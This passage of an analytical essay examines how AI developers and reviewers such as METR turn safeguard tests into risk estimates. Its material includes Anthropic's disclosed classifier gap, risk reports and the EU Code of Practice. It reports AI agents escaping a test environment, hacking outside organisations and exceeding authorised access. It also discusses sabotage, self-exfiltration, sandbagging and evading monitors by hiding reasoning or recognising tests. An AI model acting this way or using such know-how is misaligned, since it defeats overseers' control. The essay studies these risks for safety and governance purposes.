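50 × 0.001 = 0.05 successes a year.

Now suppose skilled testers need about 60 hours of work to get reliable help from the protected model. If 40 of the 50 attackers would give up before then and 10 would carry on, only those 10 get help. The AI then adds 0.01 successes a year, and the safeguards prevent 80% of the harm it would otherwise have added. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

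| Assumption | Successes the AI adds per year | Share of added harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.010 | 80% |
| Monitoring stops half of the ten who carry on | 0.005 | 90% |
| The ten who carry on are four times as likely to succeed, with or without AI | 0.040, instead of 0.080 without safeguards | 50% |
| Someone publishes a way past the safeguards, which works for four weeks of the year | 0.013 | 74% |
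| The published method works for six months | 0.030 | 40% |

The test result is 60 hours in every row. Detection improves the outcome because an attacker who loses his account has to start again, or may come to the attention of the police. Capability matters because more persistent attackers are probably also more skilled, and if so, counting the attackers stopped overstates the benefit. Once a method is public, the original testers' effort is a poor guide to the next attacker's, and how quickly the developer notices and repairs the weakness matters more.

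The least certain number is how long attackers would keep trying. Sixty hours may put off the merely curious, but it adds little to a project that takes a year of laboratory work. Righetti estimates that few attackers would persist that long, but the safeguards would have to stop those few to prevent much of the harm. The testers may also differ from attackers. They know AI systems better than most would-be terrorists do, which makes their figure too low, but there are few of them, while thousands of people online look for ways past safeguards and share what they find.

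Even so, an estimate like this is more useful than a compliance rate. It shows which measurements a developer should take, and critics can dispute particular numbers. Britain's AI Security Institute asked for much the same material in its *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025). It asked developers to state what the safeguards have to achieve, describe them, collect evidence that they work, plan how to keep checking them after release, and justify the claim that all this is enough.

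The nearest published example from a company is a report on the Level 3 safeguards that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The report starts with a threat model, followed by a plan, tests, and a judgment of whether the safeguards are sufficient overall. The plan combined filters that act during a conversation, monitoring afterwards, access controls, bug bounties, threat intelligence, and a procedure for fixing weaknesses quickly. Anthropic had many people try to defeat earlier versions of the filters, then tested the versions it planned to release with automated methods and more human attempts. It acknowledged that the safeguards' effectiveness could change and committed to monitoring whether they remained sufficient.

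Such changes can be deliberate. After launching Fable 5, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier, the filter that decides which biological content to block, and retrained it to block fewer harmless requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a check that the new classifier would still generally respond to harmful content. That was a sensible check, but an attacker might need more or less effort to get past the new classifier than the old one. If the risk estimate depends on that effort, someone has to measure it again.

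### Eleven months without the classifiers

All of these tests measure how well a safeguard works when a request reaches it. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed, in the biological and chemical weapons part of its *Risk Report* (2026), that for eleven months a large group of people had used its models through a route where the biological classifiers were not blocking anything. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) quotes the disclosure at length.

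The route was through the platforms where contractors talk to the models and judge their answers to produce training material for Anthropic. The blocking classifiers did not run on any of this traffic from May 2025, when the company first released a model with these safeguards, until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges, an average of about 2,700 each. The great majority could hold open-ended conversations rather than only rate a fixed set of answers.

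Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted these people. Anthropic found that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", meaning people who might seek help with known rather than novel weapons. It thought an attacker could probably have been hired, for example to do red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Anthropic's record of changes to its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026) still includes an October 2024 plan for handling requests for looser safeguards. The company would examine each partner's trustworthiness and purpose, and this vetting would compensate for the missing protection. On the contractor platforms, however, the filters were off and the vetting was often too weak to make up for them.

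The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It stopped the classifiers from blocking and the system from recording what they would have flagged. Later review would normally catch some of what a filter lets through, but this setting disabled both safeguards, much as the shared sensor disabled the alarm and the shut-off at the chemical plant.

After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent during the period and look for harmful biological content. The Next Web gives these results:

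| Transcripts that Sonnet 5 flagged as high risk | Number | What staff read |
|---|---|---|
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not stated |
| From deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| All others | 62 | All 62 |
| Total | 1,197 | |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk. One reason is that most of the conversations were short, and it believes substantial help with a weapon would take repeated exchanges over weeks.

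The review is reassuring about ordinary contractors, but less so about the person Anthropic was worried about, someone who took a red-teaming job in order to misuse the model. That person's conversations would have been among the 378, of which staff read about one in twelve. If five of the 378 had been malicious, a random sample of 30 would have had only a 34% chance of including any of them. Even then, staff might not have recognised a malicious conversation, because a real request for dangerous help can look identical to a tester's imitation of one.

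The argument from short conversations is also open to dispute. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that long use is more dangerous than a single exchange, but points out that an attacker may be stuck on one or two problems that a single good answer could solve. That seems right for a trained biologist but less so for a novice, who would probably run into a new problem every week.

The gap also led Anthropic to raise a published risk rating. In February 2026 it had rated the risk from its models' help with known biological and chemical weapons as "very low". It has now revised that rating to "low" because the February assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The assessment's weapons section did cover, under its own heading, the availability and repair of universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get a model to answer a wide range of forbidden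 questions.

The February tests of the classifiers may have been accurate, but it was wrong to assume that attackers would have to face them. Suppose a classifier stops 95 of every 100 attackers who meet it, but one attacker in ten comes in by a route where it isn't running. Then 14.5 of every 100 attackers get through instead of 5. Improving the classifier until it stops 99 in 100 would only reduce this to 10.9, while closing the unprotected route would reduce it to 5. Better resistance to jailbreaks cannot make up for missing coverage, and a report that measures only that resistance won't show that coverage is the bigger problem.

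Anthropic learned of a second such case in April 2026, when an outsider told the company that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of the report but had not discovered it on its own. thezvi infers that when someone claims to have beaten the classifiers, there is a good chance they avoided them altogether rather than defeating them.

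The revised rating reflects more than the one gap. Anthropic wrote that the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" seem more likely. This reasoning is sound, because a safeguard had failed completely, on a large scale, for most of a year without the company's routine checks detecting it. Any estimate of residual risk that relied on those checks therefore deserved less confidence, even if no contractor had ever asked about a pathogen.

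Checking whether a safeguard is running is much easier than finding out how hard it is to beat. A developer can list every route by which people reach its models, test each one daily with a harmless request that the classifier should block, and raise an alarm if the block or the log entry is missing. Chemical plant operators test their shut-offs for the same reason. Anthropic could also have checked the number of recorded flags, since people were red-teaming on these platforms for months and a complete absence of flags should have looked suspicious. A risk report could state the results of these checks for each route, and the date of the last one, without revealing anything about how to beat the classifier.

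Anthropic said it disclosed the failures partly so that other developers would check their own systems for the same gaps. According to The Next Web, no rival had published anything comparable by August 2026, so outsiders couldn't tell whether they had checked and found nothing or had not checked.

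## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews of them

The August 2026 report that disclosed the classifier gap is part of a series. Since October 2025, Anthropic has published long arguments that the catastrophic risk from its models is low, and METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models, has reviewed several of them. METR has often seen private material as well, so it can better judge whether the reasoning is sound than most critics of AI companies, who can only point out what a company left out.

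The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was a practice run. It assessed whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, and put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low. Its main disagreement was that Anthropic's tests might not reveal misaligned reasoning, meaning reasoning toward ends that the developer would reject.

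In February 2026 Anthropic began publishing such reports every three to six months. A system card comes out with a new model, but a risk report covers the whole company, including models that only its staff use. METR (2026) also prefers periodic assessments of a whole company to assessments of one model at release. An AI agent can do damage inside the company before release, and a model it never releases may never get a system card.

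### A survey of 16 people

The February report rated four risks. One was automated research, the danger that AI could do researchers' work so well that progress in AI, weapons or other fields would upset the balance of power or escape human control. Anthropic thought the stakes could be several times higher than for any other threat in the report. It found the probabilities hard to assess and had no consensus on a likelihood. Yet it called only this risk "very low" without qualification. It gave that rating because Claude Opus 4.6, then its best model, couldn't yet do everything that researchers do.

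Anthropic's tests no longer gave this argument much support, because they couldn't rule out that Opus 4.6 matched an entry-level researcher. The model scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal set of research problems. On another set it scored 0.613, above the 0.6 cutoff for ruling out that level of ability.

Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey in which it asked 16 technical staff whether Opus 4.6, with better tools and software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. According to Anthropic, none thought this was more likely than not. The median respondent estimated that the model doubled their productivity, and estimates ranged from a 30% to a 700% gain. But staff also reported that the model couldn't manage a vague, week-long task by itself.

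The answers were less clear-cut than "none" suggests. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, 11 of the 16 chose the lowest option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and five gave other answers. Anthropic contacted those five. Four of them then put the chance below 50%, and the fifth never answered the question directly, which Anthropic counted as a no.

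METR graded each of its objections. A "significant" issue adds real uncertainty but doesn't overturn the conclusion.

| METR's objection | Grade |
|---|---|
| The lowest possible answer was "below 50%" | Significant |
| Staff are probably poor judges of what AI does for their own work | Significant |
| AI could speed up research dramatically without automating all of it | Significant |
| Anthropic didn't argue that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields | Significant |
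| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a no | Significant, dropped from the updated review because METR expected a correction |
| Only 16 people answered | Minor |
| The survey's title and wording invited answers that would rule the danger out | Minor |
| Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied more risk | Minor |

The most serious problem is that the lowest answer, "unlikely", covers too wide a range. If all 16 people had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have ticked "unlikely", and Anthropic would have reported the same result as if they had all thought it was 1%. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

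The sample size also matters, though less. If one in ten of the company's technical staff thought the model would reach the threshold, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 19% of the time.

The third objection, which concerns the argument rather than the survey, is that research could speed up enormously even if people still chose its direction, as long as AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results. A model could therefore pass Anthropic's test because it couldn't completely replace a researcher, yet still create the danger the test was supposed to rule out.

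### Right, but not for the reasons given

Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of science. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's evidence.

A conclusion can be true even if the evidence offered for it is worthless. A nurse whose thermometer is stuck at 37 degrees will correctly conclude that a healthy patient has no fever, but will conclude the same about a patient who has one. The survey had a similar fault, because it could have given the same result for a much more capable model. Evidence supports a conclusion only to the extent that it would probably have looked different if the conclusion were false.

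METR's evidence does better on this test. If Opus 4.6 had been able to automate a branch of science, some of its many users would probably have noticed and said so. But that evidence didn't exist when the model was released. A company deciding whether to release a model can't cite months of uneventful public use, and if the feared harm is irreversible, it can't safely wait to see what happens.

METR started its review on March 6 and sent Anthropic the finished versions on April 27. In April, Anthropic also introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model that neither the report nor the review covered.

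### How the August report divides up the risk

The August 2026 report is 186 pages long and describes the situation as of July 15. Its longest argument is about misalignment in two models, Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable one called Model 2, which only Anthropic's staff use.

Anthropic defines misalignment as a property of a particular computation, so a model can be misaligned in one situation and not in another. Under the definition, which thezvi quotes in full, a computation is misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has written for its models. Honest mistakes don't count. thezvi objects that recent failures at OpenAI caused mostly incidental damage, which a definition based on intent could miss.

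The report considers eight ways in which misalignment could lead to catastrophe. A model might hold back effort on safety research in general, or undermine particular projects. It might plant hidden flaws in code or training data that help later models misbehave. It might copy itself out of the company, or keep running inside it without permission. It might also interfere with research at other AI companies or decisions in major governments.

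Anthropic divides the misalignment that could arise by accident in these eight ways into three types. Known misalignment is the kind that it has reason to think exists. Unknown pervasive misalignment would appear across a broad range of situations, so testers ought to run into it. Unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only in circumstances narrow enough for testers to miss. For each type, Anthropic multiplies three factors:

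risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

The total for the eight pathways is the sum over the three types. Anthropic fills in the factors with words:

| Type | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since staff have seen it | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | Severe by definition | Somewhat low |
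| Unknown, context-dependent | Low when combined with the harm | Low when combined with the probability | Low |

Two further claims cover what the table leaves out. The first is that the eight pathways are a sufficient list, and the second is that there is little risk from misalignment that a person or an AI deliberately builds in.

This has the same structure as the risk models for epidemics and ransomware, but the probabilities are given in words, which can't be multiplied. Anthropic calls the harm from pervasive misalignment "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. If that means a 60% chance of prevention, and "very low" means 1 in 1,000, then the chance of unprevented harm is 0.001 × 0.4, or 1 in 2,500. But the report's wording also allows "very low" to mean 1 in 50, which makes the chance 1 in 125, or 20 times higher.

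The argument for the last column is partly statistical. A model trying to cause serious harm would probably need many attempts, and Anthropic would need to catch only one. If a monitor catches 1 attempt in 10, it has a 96% chance of catching at least one of 30. This assumes that the attempts are independent, which they wouldn't be if the model had learned what the monitor misses. Another difficulty, raised by thezvi, is that Anthropic already tolerates some of the misbehaviour it sees, so staff would have to recognise that a dangerous attempt was different.

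### The claim that the others depend on

Claim 1 in the report is that "models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". A covert capability is an ability to deliberately evade Anthropic's testing and monitoring of its models. The evidence is mostly that models do badly when testers ask them to do the things that hiding would require: reasoning without writing it down, leaving important matters out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and choosing the right moment to misbehave.

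Many of the entries in the table rely on Claim 1, although it isn't one of the factors listed. Anthropic has looked for severe misalignment and hasn't found it, but this counts as evidence only if the models couldn't have hidden it. thezvi notes that Anthropic accepts this and says many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

Claim 1 is therefore a shared point of failure, like the pressure sensor at the chemical plant. If Claim 1 has, say, a 1 in 20 chance of being false, the arguments that depend on it have at least a 1 in 20 chance of failing together, however many there are.

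### From "we saw no sign" to "it is unlikely"

A failure to find something is evidence that it isn't there, but how strong that evidence is depends on how likely the search was to find it. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is severely misaligned. A test would catch this 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the chance falls to

(0.05 × 0.1) ÷ (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 1) = 0.5%.

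A second, independent test that finds nothing brings it down to 0.05%.

Now suppose that one in five severely misaligned models can recognise tests and behaves well enough to pass all of them, while the others still pass 10% of the time. A severely misaligned model passes the first test with probability 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, so the same clean result leaves about a 1.5% chance that the model is severely misaligned. A second clean test lowers this to 1.1%, but more tests of the same kind can never bring it below 1.0%. The hepatitis test that always misses certain variants of the virus has the same limitation.

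Anthropic lists as limitations that its models may recognise tests more often, and have stronger covert capabilities, than it believes. It argues that recognition only partly undermines its tests. thezvi replies that recognition would undermine them much more if the model were dangerously misaligned, and the arithmetic supports him. If four in five misaligned models could recognise a test, a clean result would lower the chance of misalignment only from 5% to 4.1%. Measuring how often ordinary models recognise tests doesn't establish the rate for misaligned models, which have more reason to look out for them.

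The best response is to measure how often the tests catch known cases. Anthropic has deliberately trained some models to misbehave, which lets it check whether its methods find the misbehaviour, but it considers the misbehaviour in those models fairly easy to spot. A model that became misaligned by accident might also behave differently from one made misaligned on purpose, so a detection rate for one may not apply to the other.

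What a company concludes from its records depends on how well it searches them. In 2026 Anthropic looked for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the first search found three cases but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material for METR. The company then ran a far larger search, which found the same four cases and no others as serious.

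The larger search is better evidence, partly because it found all four incidents that Anthropic already knew about. But four is a small sample, and a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Known incidents are also likely to be easier to find than unknown ones, since someone has already found them.

METR, too, counts "noteworthy absences of evidence" among its sources when it judges what AI can do. That is reasonable for abilities that many people would notice and report. An absence of evidence is weaker support for the claim that a model is aligned, because a misaligned model might have a reason to hide the evidence.

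### Why "very low" became "low"

In February, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible". In August, it gave the corresponding risk a higher rating, "low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

Taken together, Anthropic's claims still pointed to a very low risk from the eight pathways. According to thezvi, the company chose "low" out of caution because its uncertainty had grown. That is a sensible response to the incidents, none of which was a catastrophe but which made it more likely that Anthropic was wrong about how its models behave or how quickly it would notice. In a numerical model, this added uncertainty would widen the range and usually raise the average, even if the central estimate stayed the same.

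thezvi also points out that the overall rating could hardly have been lower than "low". Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. He would have preferred "low" even if he had accepted all the other claims, given how likely it is that the whole framework has overlooked something.

### METR's verdicts in the autumn

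In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one, so the August argument had the same weakness as the February survey.

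METR's reason for agreeing matters as much as its agreement, because an argument that a model isn't capable enough has to be made again for each new model and will eventually fail, while good safeguards might also protect against the next model. Anthropic's Claim 1 also argues that the model isn't capable enough.

A second review, on November 5, covered automated research. Anthropic had reworded its threshold for this risk since February. According to SiliconANGLE, the threshold is now reached when progress is twice as fast as it was before AI began to speed it up. Anthropic said its models hadn't reached that point, though it was less confident than before. Thezvi reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% on Anthropic's measure of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

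METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. These findings are compatible, because an early warning should come while the risk is still low. But the warning is of little use if the company can't tell whether the threshold has been crossed, and on that question two well-informed organisations with access to much of the same private evidence reached different answers.

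Rewording a threshold adds to this problem. thezvi found the new wording harder to follow, though acceptable. He expects that if a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects companies to act on an obvious danger that their thresholds don't cover. If he is right, a company's thresholds give outsiders a worse guide to what it will do than its judgment at the time does.

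### How independent the reviews are

The conditions of METR's reviews changed during 2026:

| Review | What METR worked from | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| April, automated research | The report, further private documents, and answers to METR's questions | Redact it or veto publication |
| October, misalignment | Anthropic's internal version of the report, and nothing else | Redact it or veto publication |
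| November, automated research | A private version of the report and extensive other private data | Redact private information, but METR could disclose that this had happened and whether its findings depended on it |

A veto is a serious weakness, because readers see only the reviews that the company allowed. If Anthropic approved every favourable review and blocked half of the unfavourable ones, the published reviews would be more favourable overall than the full set. In the spring, however, Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none had appeared. Anthropic also allowed METR to publish the finding that its evidence was inadequate, and redacted nothing in that review or the one in October.

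It also helped that METR published two versions of its reviews. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, both as it first appeared and as Anthropic planned to revise it. METR did the same for the February report on automated research. The original review lists the miscounted answer among its main findings. The updated review mentions it only in a footnote and an appendix, because METR assumed that Anthropic would correct the mistake.

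METR takes no payment for this work, but companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI give it access to their models and free use of them. This makes METR less dependent on the companies than a fee would, though it could still lose the access it relies on. Access also affected the result of the October review. METR saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and they gave it a lower opinion of the company's monitoring than the public evidence would have.

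Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an outside review of a risk report. According to thezvi, it didn't request one for the August report, and he thinks it should next time. A reviewer chosen by the trust would depend less on the people who wrote the report. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment. One concern in Claude's review was that training might have taught models to do well on the alignment tests. That concern was fair, but a review by the kind of system being assessed can't count as independent.

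### What METR wants developers to disclose

METR has since moved from reviewing companies' arguments toward collecting the evidence itself. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot assessment of AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examined the risk of a rogue deployment, in which agents run without the company's knowledge or permission. To compare incidents, METR rated both how deceptive the agent had been and how far it had knowingly gone beyond what the user wanted.

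METR now recommends that developers share evidence on alignment, control and the acceleration of research.

To assess alignment, METR wants to analyse incidents inside the company and find out whether training might be hiding evidence of worse problems. Suppose a developer finds that a model lies in 10% of tests and trains it until it lies in none. The model may have become honest, or it may have learned to recognise those tests. The score is zero in both cases, so a reviewer needs to know what the developer trained the model on as well as how it scored.

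Control concerns whether AI agents inside the company could do serious harm without anyone catching them. Assessing this is useful because it doesn't require knowing a model's goals. If a company can show that even a model trying to do harm would be caught in time, it needs to rely less on the claim that its models are well behaved.

METR wants to know how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own progress. In its review of the February report, it suggested tracking how efficient Anthropic's algorithms become and how much Anthropic spends on different parts of its research. These figures could show a change earlier than a survey, and they don't depend on employees' impressions of their own productivity. They would still need careful interpretation, because a company can also speed up by hiring people or buying more computers.

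These proposals don't specify how much of the evidence the public would see. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outside auditors can verify much yet. She argues that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that someone could clearly confirm or refute, and that no one has settled how to measure whether an AI might try to take control. Good results on alignment tests may mean only that training taught the models to do well on those tests. She thinks the evidence has to become public before anyone can develop a standard for auditors to apply.

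### Safety cases and risk models

The August report is close to a safety case, with numbered claims that together support a conclusion. Touzet and colleagues at SaferAI hold that a safety case can't replace a risk model, because readers can find every claim reasonable and still not know how much risk remains, how it compares with a limit, or which safeguard would reduce it most.

Defenders of structured arguments answer that numbers would mislead where there are no data. Nobody has a count of models that secretly undermined safety research, and Anthropic's own staff couldn't agree on how likely automated research was. Numbers misled in the 1975 reactor study, where the figure for the control rods hid a millionfold difference between two models' results. Anyone writing out the argument would at least have had to mention that difference.

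Both sides have a point, and they partly have different uses in mind. A written argument is better for finding the assumption that everything else depends on. Readers of the August report can see that Claim 1 is crucial, while in a product of nine factors it might not appear at all. But a company that gives a rating is making a claim about quantity, and "low" has no clear meaning until the company says what range of probabilities it covers. Anthropic could state such a range without claiming to know where the true risk falls within it. It could also state how the rating would change if Claim 1 were false.

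Even a rough figure would have exposed the weak point in the February report. At most, the survey showed that 15 employees put the chance below 50%. If Anthropic had written that number next to "very low", it would have had to explain how the number supported that conclusion.

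## The European Code of Practice: linking tests to risk as a legal duty

In the cases so far, AI companies largely decided for themselves how to argue from test results to risk. In the European Union, companies that offer the most capable models now have a legal duty to assess and reduce the risks.

The duty comes from Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which applies to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities and could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. According to MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis*, Article 55 requires the provider, the company that puts the model on the market, to evaluate it using standardised protocols. The provider must also assess and reduce the risk, but the Act gives little detail on how.

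*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) supplied the detail in its safety and security chapter, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary. Providers that sign can use it to demonstrate compliance, though following it isn't conclusive proof. The chapter's chairs wrote in a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's web edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*, that they had drafted the chapter for only about 5 to 15 companies.

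### From a list of risks to a decision

The Code requires a full assessment before a model goes on sale. The last column applies each step to the virology model that scored 70%.

| Step | What the provider has to do | For the virology model |
|---|---|---|
| Identify risks | Consider at least four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and large-scale manipulation. Look for others, and write scenarios | A science graduate uses the model to make a known virus |
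| Gather information | Use sources such as past incidents, published research, expert interviews and comparisons with other models | How often graduates succeed without AI |
| Evaluate the model | Run tests suited to the risk, including open-ended ones | The 70% score, and perhaps an uplift trial |
| Model the risk | Specify the pathways to harm | Which steps stop most graduates, and which of those steps the questions cover |
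| Estimate the risk | Give a probability and a severity | Added attacks per year, and deaths per attack |
| Decide | Apply criteria set out in the company's safety framework, with a safety margin | Whether the model needs more safeguards before release |
| Report | Send the AI Office the results and the reasons | The whole argument |

If the risk isn't acceptable, the provider has to restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess it again. The steps don't have to run strictly in this order. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the risk modelling should inform how the tests are designed.

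The Code addresses all six links between a score and a risk claim. It even requires testers to be as skilled at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the scenario. It covers the baseline least, because providers have to compare model scores with human scores only "where applicable".

The Code partly exempts models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The provider doesn't need outside evaluators if it shows that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, and that nothing else makes it more dangerous. Any model that went on sale before the Code appeared can serve as the reference, as long as the provider knows enough about it and there are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 all went on sale early enough to qualify,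 although none of their reports showed how the company got from its biology scores to its conclusion.

### What counts as an estimate

The Code's central requirement is that "Signatories will estimate the probability and severity of harm for the systemic risk." The ISO/IEC guide defines risk in the same terms. None of the three model reports from spring 2025 contained such an estimate.

But the provider may give the estimate in words. The Code's examples include a score such as "moderate" or "critical", a probability paired with an impact, such as "unlikely" and "high", and numerical ranges for probability and damage. Anthropic's estimate of "low" would therefore be in an acceptable format.

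The provider also does not have to base its decision on the risk estimate. For the four named risks, it must define measurable tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier higher than the model has reached. Including risk estimates in a tier's definition is optional. A provider could estimate the probability of an epidemic and then base its decision mainly on a capability threshold, as companies already do.

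The Code connects the tiers to risk by requiring providers to justify how the tiers keep the risk acceptable. Koessler and colleagues similarly recommended basing decisions on capability thresholds and using risk to set those thresholds. The Code lets providers decide what level of risk is acceptable, as the medical device standard does for manufacturers.

The safety margin must allow for tests that didn't bring out a model's full ability, for how accurate similar past assessments were, and for safeguards that people get around or switch off. Suppose the developer of the virology model sets a tier at 75%, and outside testers scored its last two models 8 points higher than its own staff did. If its staff score a new model at 70%, the true figure could be 78%, so the developer should treat the model as having reached the tier. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" and the provider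 to explain it, but doesn't specify a size.

### With and without safeguards

The provider's report must compare "systemic risks with safety and security mitigations implemented" and "with the model fully elicited". It must compare risks rather than test scores. In the earlier example of 50 would-be attackers, the provider would report that the AI adds 0.05 successful attacks a year without safeguards and 0.01 with them. Meta's paired ratings of Muse Spark already have the right form but lack the reasoning.

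The phrase "fully elicited" should be clearer. The Code defines elicitation as technical work to bring out everything a model can do, but this clause does not state that the safeguards must be off. Other passages support that reading, since the testing team must have adequate access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and the glossary normally counts such versions as part of "the model". Still, a provider that wanted to avoid the comparison could argue that it had elicited its finished product as fully as the filters allowed. Adding "without safeguards" to the clause would have ruled out that argument.

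The provider must also test its safeguards against attack, and the more the decision depends on a safeguard, the more thorough the testing must be. The provider must consider whether anyone has circumvented or deactivated the safeguard, and how likely its effectiveness is to change. That would include cases like Anthropic's classifiers, which a setting had switched off for contractors. A provider that tested only how well its filter resists jailbreaks wouldn't fully meet the Code's requirements.

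### Who gets to see the reasoning

Each provider sends the AI Office a Model Report by the time the model goes on sale, or up to 15 business days later if the office believes the provider is acting in good faith and has received an interim report. The provider may redact only what national security law requires. The report must give a detailed justification for calling the risks acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification "would no longer hold". In 2025, Stein-Perlman had asked the companies to publish something very similar.

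The report must also include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random selection prevents the provider from picking flattering examples. The provider generally has to update the report every six months for its most capable models.

The public gets much less information than the AI Office does. A provider has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risk, and may remove sensitive details. No full Model Report appears to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether the reasoning that companies send it is better than what they publish.

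The Code is stronger on outside testing. An evaluator counts as independent only if it doesn't depend on the provider financially, operationally or in its management. After a model's release, the provider must also give independent evaluators free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies for the exemption. The provider normally can't delay or block their findings for more than 30 business days. Anthropic could veto METR's reviews in April and October 2026, but METR was reviewing Anthropic's arguments, not testing a marketed model.

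### Signatories and the first enforcement steps

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the first to sign the Code, in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still comply with Article 55, but they have to show that they comply some other way.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. For models already on the market by then, providers have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, it can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

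The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed the requests but didn't name the companies, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

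By October it was public that the AI Office had requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report on the requests, which followed two incidents in the summer. An OpenAI agent had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents.

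In early December, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the AI Office was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them that month or in January. These cases are about what happened during testing, and Virkkunen described the requests as covering security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. The cases may therefore reveal little about what the AI Office considers an adequate estimate of risk.

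### "State of the art" without a method

The Code requires providers to use "at least state-of-the-art" methods both to model and to estimate risk. Its glossary defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice is whatever providers of such models accept as the best way to assess and reduce the risk, so the baseline that state-of-the-art methods must go beyond depends on what the companies themselves accept.

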